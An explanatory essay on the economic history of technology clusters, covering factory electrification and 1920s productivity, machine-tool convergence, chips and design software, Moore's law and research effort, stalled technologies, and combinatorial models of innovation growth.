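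Makers of chlorine, caustic soda and industrial abrasives went to Niagara for the same reason. Their case is good evidence that electrification caused these industries to grow, because some of the chemistry was much older. Humphry Davy had isolated sodium and potassium with batteries in 1807, but electrochemistry remained mostly a laboratory technique until dynamos made current cheap. By the early 1980s, electrolysis, electric furnaces and similar processes used about a third of the electricity in American manufacturing, according to Devine. Power companies, in turn, came to use aluminium in their transmission lines.

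Inventors did not have to work near electrical engineers to find new uses for electricity. In *Crossover Inventions and Knowledge Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, Lo and Sutthiphisal studied inventions that applied electricity in other American industries in the late nineteenth century, and found that knowledge spillovers between industries had little influence on where these inventions came from. This fits Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, in which cheaper power encourages invention even if nobody shares knowledge. It fits less well with the idea that electricity spread mainly because engineers in neighbouring industries learned from one another.

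### Line shafts, group drive and unit drive

American factories took about forty years to get much more out of electricity than they had from steam. In the table below, the electric share is electricity's share of the total power capacity driving factory machinery. The other two columns are indexes (1879 = 100). All figures come from Devine's two studies.

| Year | Electric share | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
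|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 1% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Electric motors' share of factory power more than doubled between 1909 and 1919, but output per hour rose by only 12%. In the next decade the share rose by a similar number of percentage points, and output per hour rose by 72%. Output per unit of capital, which had been falling for forty years, rose by half. The spread of motors therefore can't explain the timing. During the 1920s, manufacturers changed how they arranged their factories around the motors.

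In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned metal shafts that ran along the ceiling of every floor, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. The shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were working, and the machines had to stand in rows parallel to them. The earliest electric factories kept the shafts and belts and replaced only the engine. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms.

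From the 1890s, some manufacturers divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a shorter shaft. The General Electric plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting. Group drive, as this system was known, let a factory shut down one department while the others kept working. It also typically used 20% to 25% less coal, but fuel made up only about 0.5% to 3% of production costs, so this saved less than 1% of the total.

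Unit drive, in which each machine had its own motor, was more important because it got rid of the shafts. Manufacturers could arrange machines in the order of the work. They could install overhead cranes and better lighting where the belts had been, and extend a building without rehanging any shafts. In 1901, Francis Crocker, a professor of electrical engineering at Columbia University, summarised reports from manufacturers who had switched to electric drive. Many had raised output by 20% to 30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. Manufacturers with disappointing results were probably less keen to report them, but even a quarter of that gain would have been worth several times the saving in coal.

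Devine gives several reasons why unit drive became common only after the First World War. Unit drive needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its machine's heaviest load, whereas machines in a group rarely all needed full power at once. Toolmakers also had to redesign their machines to work with motors, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had done so for only 30% of their products. And most factories with motors still generated their own electricity in 1909, which small firms could rarely afford to do. By 1919, power companies supplied 57% of the motor capacity in manufacturing.

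Old factories were another obstacle. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) argues that adoption was slow before the 1920s mainly because replacing factories that still worked was unprofitable. Between 1899 and 1909, manufacturers added about as much steam power to drive machines directly as they did electric power, so many were still extending the old system 25 years after the first factory motor. Devine mentions a shoe factory in Maine that kept its line shafts until 1962.

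Paul David had made this history famous around 1990 by comparing the dynamo with the computer, whose effects economists were then struggling to find in the productivity figures. He and Wright measure total factor productivity, which is output relative to the combined inputs of labour and capital. In American manufacturing it grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades before 1919, and by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

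Britain and Japan had similar accelerations. British manufacturing went from 0.6% a year before the First World War to 1.9% a year in 1924–37, and Japanese manufacturing from 2.2% in 1908–20 to 4.3% in the 1920s. Once they started, both countries electrified their factories faster than the United States had. David and Wright attribute this to their starting later, which let British and Japanese firms adopt a mature technology without repeating every American mistake. In Japan, small motors also allowed workshops that had never used steam to mechanise for the first time. The forty-year delay therefore seems to be typical of the pioneer rather than of every country that electrified.

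### How much of the 1920s surge came from electricity

Electricity probably accounts for less of the productivity surge than its timing suggests. *A Vision of the Growth Process in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, 2015) estimates that electricity contributed 28% of the growth in total factor productivity in American manufacturing during the 1920s, including spillovers. That is a large share for one technology, but almost three-quarters of the growth came from other causes.

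Bakker and colleagues also question whether the breadth of the surge points to electricity. The economist Arnold Harberger distinguished yeast-like growth, which raises every industry together, from mushroom-like growth, which appears in unpredictable places for many different reasons. David and Wright see yeast-like growth in the 1920s. Bakker and colleagues agree that the growth was widespread, but they find that electricity's contribution varied *more* from industry to industry than the contribution of everything else. If electricity had acted like yeast, its contribution should have varied less. They conclude that the growth probably had many separate causes.

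International comparisons also provide weaker evidence that electricity raised productivity than the British and Japanese cases suggest. Ristuccia and Solomou (2014), in *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?*, compared electricity use in manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan, and found no general boost to productivity as electric power spread. This is a problem for any theory in which adopting a general-purpose technology reliably raises productivity, but less of one for David and Wright, who expect the size of the effect to depend on local conditions.

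One of those conditions was the price of labour. The United States had received more than a million European immigrants a year in the decade before 1914, but the war and then new laws cut off the supply. After 1920, real hourly wages in industry were 50% to 70% higher than they had been a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired and tried harder to keep their workers. David and Wright say this change was largely independent of electricity, but that the two reinforced each other because electric factories needed reliable workers and high wages made efficient layouts more valuable.

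Reverse causation is also a problem. David and Wright found that capital productivity rose most in the industries that electrified most. But an industry that was growing quickly would have built new factories anyway, and a new factory in the 1920s had new motors, machines and layout all at once, so a correlation across industries can't separate their effects.

### What arrived beside electricity

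The internal combustion engine would probably have arrived at about the same time without public electricity supplies. Nikolaus Otto built his four-stroke engine in 1876, before Edison sold any power, and used a flame to ignite the fuel. Rudolf Diesel's engine of the 1890s ignited its fuel by compression. Many car engines used electric sparks, and the electric starter made cars easier to use from 1912, but these relied on batteries or small generators in the car. Electricity mattered more in making cars than in inventing them. Ford's Highland Park plant, for example, used electric motors to drive machines both in groups and individually.

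The chemical industry depended only partly on electricity. William Perkin made the first commercial synthetic dye in 1856, long before power stations. In 1905, a Norwegian company began making fertiliser by using electric arcs to extract nitrogen from the air, which was practical only with very cheap hydroelectricity. From 1913, the German firm BASF made ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen by the Haber–Bosch process, which relied on high pressure and a catalyst. This process eventually replaced the arc method and transformed farming.

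David and Wright name three other developments that came together with electrification in factories: Ford's moving assembly line, automated handling of materials, and continuous chemical production. Automated handling didn't generally require electricity, though battery-powered forklifts benefited from cheap power for recharging. Chemical plants depended more on electricity, for controls and sometimes for heat. David and Wright treat all three as part of the electrical revolution. This seems to overstate electricity's role, at least for assembly lines, since manufacturers could have moved work past a row of machines without it, though less conveniently.

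Electricity brought about aluminium smelting, because the process itself requires current and had no practical substitute for it. It improved car production but did not determine when cars appeared, and it did very little for the first synthetic dyes. Grouping all three as "the technologies of electrification" would make electricity seem responsible for far more new technologies than it was.

### The case for a single great cluster

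Some historians, including Vaclav Smil in *Creating the Twentieth Century* (2005), think the years before the First World War brought the greatest cluster of innovations in history. Smil's book covers 1867 to 1914, from the first practical designs for dynamos to just after the first large-scale synthesis of ammonia. His cluster includes electricity, the internal combustion engine, new materials, chemical synthesis and new means of communication. He stresses how quickly inventors turned scientific knowledge into products and how much of modern life still depends on what they made.

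The economist Robert Gordon reaches a similar view from productivity figures. He described growth in American total factor productivity between 1891 and 1972 as "one big wave", fastest from 1928 to 1950, and attributed it to four groups of technologies: electricity, the internal combustion engine, chemicals and pharmaceuticals, and communication and entertainment. Gordon and Smil are probably describing the same technologies, but Gordon's period is centred about forty years later because he dates their effects on the economy, while Smil dates their invention and early use.

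Bakker and colleagues tested Gordon's claim and found that his four groups accounted for just under 40% of American productivity growth between 1899 and 1941. Their contribution rose from 0.3 percentage points a year in 1899–1909 to almost 0.75 in 1929–41. Large sectors such as wholesale and retail trade contributed much more than new ones such as electrical machinery. But shops benefited from lorries and telephones, so measuring growth by sector may understate how much the new technologies contributed.

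The dates are harder to defend as evidence of a statistical cluster. Forty-seven years is very long for a burst, and Smil chose the period in hindsight. On Haustein and Neuwirth's list, innovation slowed sharply after 1901, well before the supposed cluster ended, and the first patent wave that Kelly and colleagues identified was over by 1880. The 1880s and 1890s may well have been exceptional, but the case for 1867 to 1914 rests more on the importance of the innovations than on their number.

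A large cluster of technologies also doesn't need a single cause. The links from cheap power to motors and aluminium are strong, but those from power stations to cars and dyes are weak. If all these technologies did arrive unusually close together, something else, such as better science, steel or machining, probably helped several of them at once.

### Whether electricity was a general-purpose technology

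Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas tested in 2004 whether electricity was a general-purpose technology. Petralia (2018) reports that they examined patents held by publicly traded companies in the 1920s and rejected the idea. A general-purpose technology should produce patents that inventors in many fields cite. A common measure of a patent's generality is 1 − Σ*sⱼ*², where *sⱼ* is the share of its later citations that come from field *j*. The score is 0 if all the citations come from one field and 0.8 if they come equally from five fields.

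This probably doesn't settle the matter. Patents from the 1920s came about forty years after the main inventions in power generation, so many of them must have covered specialised improvements. The gap in citation records before 1947 also hides most of these patents' early influence. Citations also leave out people who used a product without building on the idea behind it. An inventor who fits a standard motor to a new printing press has no reason to cite a patent on motors, and a manufacturer who rearranges a factory usually patents nothing.

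Petralia mentions another patent study, by Feldman and Yoon, which found that a method of recombining genetic material does have the characteristics of a general-purpose technology. It would be odd if this method qualified and electricity did not, since many more industries use electricity. Petralia concludes that either no technology fully meets the theoretical criteria or the usual measures are unsuitable. The measures seem more likely to be the problem, at least for electricity.

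The economic historian Alexander Field doubts that his discipline needs the concept of a general-purpose technology. He attributes growth between the wars to varied sources, with manufacturing dominant in the 1920s and progress spread much more widely in the 1930s. David and Wright use the term, but they worry that lists of such technologies have become too long. Some now include lasers, the factory system and chemical engineering, and the label explains little if nearly every important technology qualifies.

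The concept also fits almost any pattern of growth unless economists say in advance when the gains should come. *General purpose technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) dates the era of electrification from 1894 to 1930 and finds that productivity growth tended to be lower in such eras than at other times. Supporters can say that growth is slow while people learn to use the technology and rebuild around it, and speeds up afterwards. Without a prediction of the timing, neither slow nor fast growth is much evidence for the concept.

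The best reply to Field is that Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model is more specific than the label "general-purpose technology". It implies that cheaper power should lead to new uses, new uses should lead to cheaper power, and firms able to influence both should subsidise one to benefit the other. Edison's company did roughly this when it promoted motors to raise daytime demand, and Detroit Edison did exactly this when it lent motors out. Historians could describe these events without using the label, but they would still need the model's mechanism to explain them.

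## Machine tools and computing: tools shared by many industries

Industries that never trade with each other can still speed up each other's progress if they use the same tools. A gunmaker and a sewing-machine maker have different customers, but both have to cut hard metal into small parts that fit together. If a toolmaker solves that problem for one of them, the other can buy the solution. In *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910*, the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg (1963) used the term "technological convergence" to describe how industries with unrelated products came to depend on the same few techniques. In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, the users of a core technology help one another by making it worth improving. Rosenberg's history adds that the solution to one industry's problem is often what another industry needs.

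### From muskets to cars

Machine tools are powered machines that cut or shape metal. American firms used almost none in 1820, but metalworking firms had about 1,050,000 by 1930, as Thomson reports in *Understanding Machine Tool Development in the United States* (2010). Several important types came from gun-making. Armouries wanted interchangeable parts, which required more accuracy than most workers could achieve with a hand file. By 1827, the armoury at Harper's Ferry, Virginia, was using die forging, in which a hammer drives hot metal into a mould. Sewing-machine makers had adopted a version of it by 1856.

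Brown and Sharpe, of Providence, Rhode Island, passed on more of these techniques than most companies. In 1861, the nearby Providence Tool Company won a contract for muskets, which needed a lot of drilling. Workers filed the drills' spiral grooves by hand. According to the Science Museum Group's *Brown and Sharpe first universal milling machine*, Providence Tool's superintendent, Frederick Howe, asked Joseph Brown for a better method. Brown invented a machine with a rotating cutter that could make the spirals and also do general machine-shop work. He shipped the first one in 1862.

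Brown also improved the turret lathe, which large gunmakers were already using in the 1850s. It holds several cutting tools in a revolving head, so an operator can use one after another without stopping to change them. Howe wanted turret lathes for making muskets, and Brown wanted them for the sewing machines his company made under contract. Bicycle makers later used new turret lathes to shape wheel hubs, and locomotive builders then used the same lathes to make crankpins.

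Precision grinding spread from sewing machines to bicycles and cars. In the mid-1870s Henry Leland, who ran Brown and Sharpe's sewing-machine department, persuaded Brown that a machine for grinding straight and tapered parts would sell widely. Bicycles then created a large new demand for grinding, because the balls in their bearings had to be hard, round and almost identical. Leland later became president of Cadillac, and another Brown and Sharpe employee, Charles Norton, left to develop heavier grinding machines for car factories. One of Norton's machines reportedly finished in 15 minutes crankshaft work that had taken skilled workers five hours by hand.

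Many of Brown's other employees took their skills elsewhere too. Thomson traced 106 prominent workers and found that almost 70% had left, joining or founding 91 other firms. Some factories also moved into new products. Albert Pope made his first bicycles in 1878 in a corner of a sewing-machine plant in Hartford, Connecticut. Many plants that made only bicycles in 1900 were mainly making cars by 1905.

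McDougall (1966), in *Machine Tool Output, 1861–1910*, used Brown and Sharpe's shipping records to count the machine tools that each industry bought. The table shows some of the main buyers:

| Years | Sewing and shoe machinery | Electrical equipment | Calculators and cash registers | Bicycles | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1861–64 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1870–74 | 135 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1880–84 | 120 | 60 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
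| 1890–94 | 93 | 157 | 101 | 32 | 0 |
| 1895–99 | 140 | 538 | 183 | 267 | 55 |
| 1900–04 | 253 | 797 | 716 | 78 | 268 |

Gunmakers, which the table leaves out, bought half of the 201 machines shipped before 1865. The counts are incomplete because 38% of Brown and Sharpe's machines went to sales agents or unknown buyers. The company made less than 3% of the country's machine tools in 1900, so its customers may not have been typical.

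At first, shared tools produced a sequence of new industries more than a cluster. American factories were making sewing machines in the 1850s, bicycles in the late 1870s and cars around 1900. The 1890s look more like a cluster, since bicycles, cash registers, electrical equipment and cars all created demand for light machine tools within about a decade. Perhaps the tools had become so versatile by then that a new product needed few special ones. But rising incomes could also have created a market for all these products at once.

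McDougall warns against giving light machine tools much credit for America's early industrialisation. Brown and Sharpe did not ship its thousandth machine tool until 1875, and it shipped more than half of its first 23,658 between the start of 1899 and mid-1905. A few tools can still have a large effect, since one milling machine can cut parts for thousands of guns. Even so, given these figures, convergence is unlikely to have transformed American manufacturing much before the 1890s.

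The industries that bought machine tools also helped improve them. *The Development and Use of Machine Tools in Historical Perspective* (Carlsson, 1983) describes how car makers needed tougher steel, quieter gears and better bearings so that cars could cope with rough roads. Toolmakers later used some of these improvements in their own machines. When Henry Ford's moving assembly line cut car assembly time from a day and a half to an hour and a half, machine shops could not supply parts quickly enough, so toolmakers had to build faster machines.

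This was mutual acceleration, but there is little sign that invention sped up relative to the size of the industry. Thomson counted American patents on metal-cutting lathes, which rose from less than one a year around 1840 to about 92 a year in 1920–21. The annual rate per thousand workers in the machinery industry rose from 0.05 around 1840 to 0.30 in 1870–71, then fell to 0.12 in 1920–21. Even the early rise may be exaggerated, because inventors did not patent some important early machines, including the turret lathe.

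### How chips help to design chips

Computing works in a similar way, with many industries drawing on techniques that competing suppliers have developed. Bresnahan (2019), in *Technological change in ICT in light of ideas first learned*, applies Rosenberg's ideas to it and points out that the main customers for some computing products are technologists themselves. Chip designers are an example, because they use computers to design the chips that go into later computers:

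| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors | Pure silicon, chemicals and precise factory equipment | Small, cheap switches |
| Integrated circuits | Transistors and the wiring between them | Chips that calculate or store data |
| Computers | Chips, electricity and programs | Cheap calculation |
| Design software | Calculation and an engineer's description of a circuit | Tested layouts and patterns for printing them |
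| Better chips | New layouts and more precise factory equipment | More transistors for the same money |

Bell Labs researchers invented the transistor in 1947. In 1959, Jean Hoerni of Fairchild Semiconductor worked out how to make transistors entirely from one side of a silicon wafer, which let his colleagues connect several on the same piece of silicon to make an integrated circuit, or chip. The space programme was an important early customer. In 1962, engineers at MIT chose a Fairchild chip containing a single logic gate for the Apollo Guidance Computer, and each computer used about 4,000 chips, according to the Computer History Museum (2017).

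Engineers drew the first chips by hand, according to the Computer History Museum's *1966*, a short history of design software. By 1966, James Koford and his colleagues at IBM could display a circuit on a screen, check it for errors and have a computer turn it into patterns for masks, the stencils that manufacturers use to print circuits. Koford then joined Fairchild, which was designing custom chips on an IBM mainframe by 1967.

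At that point chips contributed very little to the design of new chips, because IBM's mainframes still relied mostly on modules of separate transistors. IBM switched to integrated circuits around 1970, but much of the design work stayed manual. Layout systems in the 1970s ran on minicomputers and were so expensive that designers did not use them directly. Full-time operators entered layouts that the designers had drawn by hand, as the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *CAD tools appear* recounts. SPICE, a program released at Berkeley in 1973, let engineers simulate a circuit and find mistakes before paying for masks.

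Without design software, chips would have stopped improving decades ago. Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, few enough to lay out by hand. Nvidia's Blackwell processor, from 2024, has 208 billion. An engineer who could draw and check 100 transistors a day would need more than five million years to lay out Blackwell. Much of the improvement in design software has therefore gone into handling larger chips, so new chips have not arrived as quickly as they otherwise could have.

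### Steady progress from growing effort

Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would double every year. In 1975, he changed this to every two years. The pace he expected therefore halved during the decade when engineers began designing chips on computers.

Even the slower pace took more and more work. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that doubling chip density every two years takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They treat the growth rate of a technology as the product of two things:

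growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers.

If the growth rate stays the same while the number of researchers rises 18-fold, research productivity falls to an eighteenth of its former level. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) puts the decline at about 6.8% a year.

A simple extension shows how much of the progress depended on hiring more researchers. Let *D* be chip density relative to its level in 1971, and suppose that the growth rate of *D* is proportional to *S*/*D*ᵝ, where *S* is the number of researchers and *β* measures how quickly the work gets harder. Doubling every two years is growth of about 35% a year. If *S* has to grow by 6.8% a year to sustain this, *β* is 0.068/0.35, or about 0.2, and each doubling takes about 15% more researchers than the last. With a constant number of researchers, density after *t* years would satisfy

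*D*ᵝ = 1 + 0.068*t*.

By 2014, density would have doubled about ten times instead of 21, and the doublings would have been getting further apart.

The loop could still have been real, since the researchers already had design software and would have needed even more people without it. Bloom and colleagues estimate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so money spent on computers and software counts as extra researchers. Some of the 18-fold increase may therefore be spending on the tools that the loop produced.

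One objection is that steady doubling is a strange standard for judging productivity. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* points out that after 25 doublings, chips were about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so the next doubling adds 32 million times as much density as the first did. By this measure, each researcher now achieves over a million times as much. That is a fair point about how much researchers accomplish, but acceleration would require doublings to come closer together, and they didn't. The toy model of AI and robotics also produced a constant doubling time, but without any growing effort from outside, whereas chip makers had to spend far more on research to keep theirs constant.

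Part of the reason is that a better chip depends on manufacturing as well as design. Manufacturers have to print finer lines, which has required new light sources, mirrors and chemicals. Engineers spent about three decades developing machines that print chips with extreme ultraviolet light. Computers helped with designing the optics, but engineers still had to build the machines and make them work reliably.

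### DNA sequencing and graphics processors

Computing has also sped up fields that contribute little to computing, such as DNA sequencing. Most sequencing machines read a genome in short fragments, and a computer works out how the fragments overlap. The company Celera used about 27 million fragments for the human genome it published in 2001. Comparing every fragment with every other would have required about 370 trillion comparisons, so Celera's software used shortcuts to find likely matches.

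Cheaper computing explains only part of the fall in the cost of sequencing. The US National Human Genome Research Institute estimates that sequencing a human genome cost about $95 million in September 2001, $7 million in October 2007 and $500 in 2022. If the cost had halved every two years, like the cost of a transistor under Moore's law, it would have been about $12 million in 2007 and still over $70,000 in 2022. Most of the extra fall after 2007 came from new machines that read millions of fragments at once. Many of these fragments were very short, so they were harder to assemble and would have been far less useful without cheap computers. Cheap sequencing thus needed advances in both chemistry and computing, and the chemistry largely determined when the price collapsed. Since sequencing has contributed almost nothing to chip design, computing was a trigger here rather than part of a feedback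 loop.

Graphics processors are closer to Rosenberg's machine tools, because games and neural networks need similar arithmetic. To draw a scene, a chip does nearly the same calculation for millions of pixels. To train a neural network, it multiplies large tables of numbers, and it can calculate many entries of the result at once. Nvidia launched its GeForce 256 graphics processor for games in 1999. In 2007, it released CUDA, software that made its chips much easier to use for other calculations. In 2009, Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng reported training some neural networks up to 70 times faster on a graphics processor than on an ordinary dual-core processor.

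In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton used two gaming graphics cards to train AlexNet, a neural network that recognises objects in photographs. Training took five to six days on 1.2 million images. In that year's ImageNet competition, the correct label was missing from the program's top five guesses for 15.3% of images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The basic training method dated from the 1980s, but researchers had lacked the computing power and data to get such good results from it. People who wanted better-looking games had paid for much of the hardware, just as an army that wanted muskets had paid for the milling machine.

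Chips and AI later began to benefit each other. In 2017, Nvidia started adding circuits to its chips designed specifically for the arithmetic in neural networks. In its financial year ending in January 2023, it earned about $15 billion from data centres and $9 billion from gaming. By then, AI was helping to pay for better chips.

### Technologies that stalled

Shared tools speed up an industry only if they help with whatever is holding it back. Nuclear engineers were among the first heavy users of computers, and they could simulate reactors far better in 1990 than in 1960. But nuclear power's share of the world's electricity peaked at about 17% in the mid-1990s and has since fallen to about 9%. Two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which started up in 2023 and 2024, were about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate of $14 billion.

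Better simulation did little to reduce the cost of building a nuclear plant. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues reported in 2020 that indirect costs, such as engineering and supervision, caused almost three-quarters of the rise in the cost of American plants between 1976 and 1987. Regulators changed safety requirements while plants were under construction, especially after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, so builders had to redo work. Electricity demand also grew more slowly after 1973, so American utilities cancelled about a hundred planned reactors. However, Jessica Lovering and colleagues found in 2016 that costs in South Korea had fallen over time, which suggests that institutions and construction practices mattered more than the physics of reactors.

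Physics was a bigger obstacle for supersonic passenger flight. Concorde first flew in 1969, three weeks after the Boeing 747, and the designers of both aircraft had similar machine tools and computers. At twice the speed of sound, Concorde's wings produced about seven tonnes of lift for each tonne of drag, compared with about 17 for a cruising 747. Concorde therefore needed more than twice as much thrust per tonne of weight, and it carried only about 100 passengers. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of sonic booms, which ruled out many of the best routes. Airlines flew only 14 Concordes, and the last retired in 2003. In June 2025, President Trump ordered regulators to repeal the ban, but repeal would not reduce the drag on supersonic aircraft.

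Around 1900, makers of electric cars could draw on shared tools, buying the same lathes as other car makers and the same motors as factories. Rosenberg cites census figures showing that most of the 4,192 motor vehicles counted in 1900 ran on steam or electricity. In *Roundtable discussion Nathan Rosenberg Memorial Issue* (Teece, 2019), the economist Kenneth Arrow recalls that electric cars were quiet and smooth and did not need cranking, but their batteries ran down. He argues that the value of a longer-lasting battery was obvious, so people must not have known how to make one.

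Better machining could not close the large gap between batteries and petrol. A lead-acid battery stored about 30 watt-hours per kilogram, while petrol contains about 12,000. Even with an engine wasting four-fifths of that energy, petrol delivered about 80 times as much per kilogram. Sony began selling lithium-ion batteries for camcorders in 1991, and makers of laptops and phones then bought enough of them to pay for decades of improvement. Tesla's first car, the 2008 Roadster, ran on 6,831 small cells of the type used in laptops.

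## New technologies as combinations of old ones

Tesla built the Roadster mostly from existing technologies, combining laptop cells with an alternating-current motor and a chassis adapted from a Lotus sports car. Making a new technology by joining existing ones is called recombination. If most inventions arise this way, each new technology can become a component of later ones, so an advance in one field gives inventors in other fields more to work with.

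The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of components. Ten components give 45 pairs, and twenty give 190. Because *n* components give *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, doubling the components roughly quadruples the pairs. The number of larger combinations grows even faster. Ten components give 1,013 combinations of two or more, and twenty give more than a million.

### More combinations than anyone can test

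In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman built a model of economic growth on this arithmetic. He compared inventors to plant breeders, who cross existing varieties hoping to get better ones. His main conclusion was that people will never run out of possible ideas, so growth is ultimately limited by their ability to turn those ideas into usable ones.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose that inventors start with ten components and can test up to 1,000 pairs a year, and that one pair in five yields a new component.

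| Year | Components at start | New pairs | Pairs tested | New components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 45 | 45 | 9 |
| 2 | 19 | 126 | 126 | 25 |
| 3 | 44 | 775 | 775 | 155 |
| 4 | 199 | 18,755 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 5 | 399 | 59,700 | 1,000 | 200 |

For three years, inventors test every pair and progress accelerates. From the fourth year on, they find 200 new components a year, however many pairs remain untested. The stock of components doubles in the fourth year, but grows by only 50% in the fifth and 33% in the sixth.

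Ideas are the limit until the cost of testing every new combination exceeds the research budget, after which research effort is the limit. In symbols, the switch happens when *cH* exceeds *J*, where *H* is the number of new combinations, *c* is the cost of testing one, and *J* is the budget. In Weitzman's own version the switch is gradual, because the chance that a combination works rises with the amount spent on it, *J*/*H*. As *H* outgrows *J*, the number of useful new ideas becomes proportional to *J* and no longer depends on *H*.

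Weitzman assumed that society spends a fixed share of its output on research. New ideas raise output, which raises the research budget, so growth settles at a steady exponential rate. The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* uses this result to explain why income per person has grown steadily for the past hundred years, even though the number of possible combinations has grown very rapidly. The chip industry also fits the model, since it needed a rapidly growing number of researchers to maintain a constant pace of improvement.

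Good engineers reject nearly all combinations without a test, so *H* greatly overstates the number of serious candidates. This selectivity only delays the point at which research effort becomes the limit. If just one pair in a thousand deserved a test, inventors would reach the same limit with about 32 times as many components, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of components.

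Weitzman's result also weakens the simplest argument for clusters, that every new technology must speed up the others by giving inventors a new component. Once inventors have more candidates than they can test, another component helps only if it is better than what they would otherwise have tried. A technology that makes tests cheaper helps much more. In the example, halving the cost of a test would double the number of new components from the fourth year on.

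### The adjacent possible

The biologist Stuart Kauffman calls everything that is one step away from what already exists the adjacent possible. For instance, Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, a paper that Kauffman co-wrote, describe the aeroplane as a combination of the glider and the internal combustion engine. Kauffman and his co-authors have studied several versions of an equation for the number of technologies, *M*. A standard one is

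*M*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *μ*)*M*ₜ + Σ *αᵢ* C(*M*ₜ, *i*),

where C(*M*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* technologies out of *M*. The sum runs over combinations of two, three and so on, up to all *M*. Each combination of *i* technologies has a chance *αᵢ* of producing a new one in each period, and a share *μ* of existing technologies disappears.

The typical result is a long flat stretch followed by a sudden rise. *The TAP equation* (Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues, 2022) starts with the extreme case in which every combination works and no technology disappears. Two technologies become 3, then 7, then 127, then about 10³⁸. If one combination in 100 works in each period, the rise comes after 85 periods, compared with 7,800 if one in 10,000 works.

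The rise is so sudden because each new technology at least doubles the number of possible combinations, since it can replace a component in any existing combination. The next technology should therefore take at most half as long to arrive. If the first took a century, the second would take 50 years or less and the third 25 or less, and infinitely many technologies would arrive within two centuries. In *Dynamics of a birth–death process based on combinatorial innovation* (2020), Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman say that in practice this "infinity" should be read as just a very large number.

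Pairs alone are enough to produce this pattern. If *M* grows at the rate *kM*², then

*M* = *M*₀/(1 − *kM*₀*t*),

which becomes infinite at *t* = 1/(*kM*₀). With ten technologies at the start and *k* = 0.0001, the number takes 500 years to reach 20, another 400 to reach 100, and only 90 more to reach 1,000. By contrast, if people could only modify single technologies, growth would be exponential and would never explode.

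The disappearance of old technologies either prevents the rise or does little to slow it. In one of Cortês and colleagues' examples, the explosion comes after 85 periods if no technologies disappear, after 167 if 0.4% disappear each period, and never if 1% do. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) mentions other work in which the ageing of technologies sometimes prevents the explosion.

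The results depend heavily on two assumptions. One is that the number of inventors never limits how many combinations people can try. Cortês and colleagues suggest adding such a limit but leave it to future work. In Weitzman's model, that limit turns explosive growth into steady growth.

The other assumption is that people can keep trying the same combination until it works. Suppose instead that they try each pair only once, and that one pair in a hundred works. Ten technologies have 45 pairs, which would yield one new technology at best. That would add only ten more pairs to try, so invention would probably soon stop. With 200 technologies, each new one would add 200 pairs, two of which would work, and growth would take off. So without retries, a long flat stretch is unlikely to lead to a takeoff by itself. Retries are somewhat realistic, because an idea that fails with poor materials may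 work with better ones.

Koppl and colleagues use a version of the model to argue that the Industrial Revolution needed no special cause, such as British institutions or Protestant religion. In their version, people can modify single goods or combine up to four, and total output is proportional to the number of kinds of goods. They fitted it to estimates of world output since AD 1. People who seize others' goods discourage invention, which lowers the success rate, but takeoff in the model is eventually certain as long as the rate stays above zero.

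That may be true, but it makes causes like institutions seem less important than they are. Halving the success rate roughly doubles the wait, so a society that would have taken off in 5,000 years would instead take about 10,000. The model's fit to world output is also weak evidence for it, since many models can produce a long flat line followed by a sharp rise. And the model implies that growth should still be accelerating, but income per person has grown at a steady rate for the last century.

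Koppl and colleagues are cautious about projecting such curves forward. They recall that in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors calculated that the world's population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow within about a decade.

Steady growth in the past doesn't rule out an explosion. Cortês and colleagues tried a variant in which people often modify single technologies and rarely combine them. The number of technologies grew exponentially for about 200 periods and then exploded, with almost no sign of this in the earlier figures. If this variant were right, nobody could predict the date of the explosion from past growth. But it also assumes an unlimited number of inventors.

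### Building blocks and bursts

Counting combinations ignores the order in which people can make them. *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (Arthur and Polak, 2004) studied this order with simulated logic circuits, which turn patterns of ones and zeros into other patterns. The program started with one simple circuit, the NAND gate, which outputs zero only when both its inputs are one. At each step, it wired together up to 12 components at random. It kept a new circuit that came closer than any existing one to performing a function on a list of goals, or that did the same job as an existing circuit with fewer components. It could then use the circuits it kept as components of later ones.

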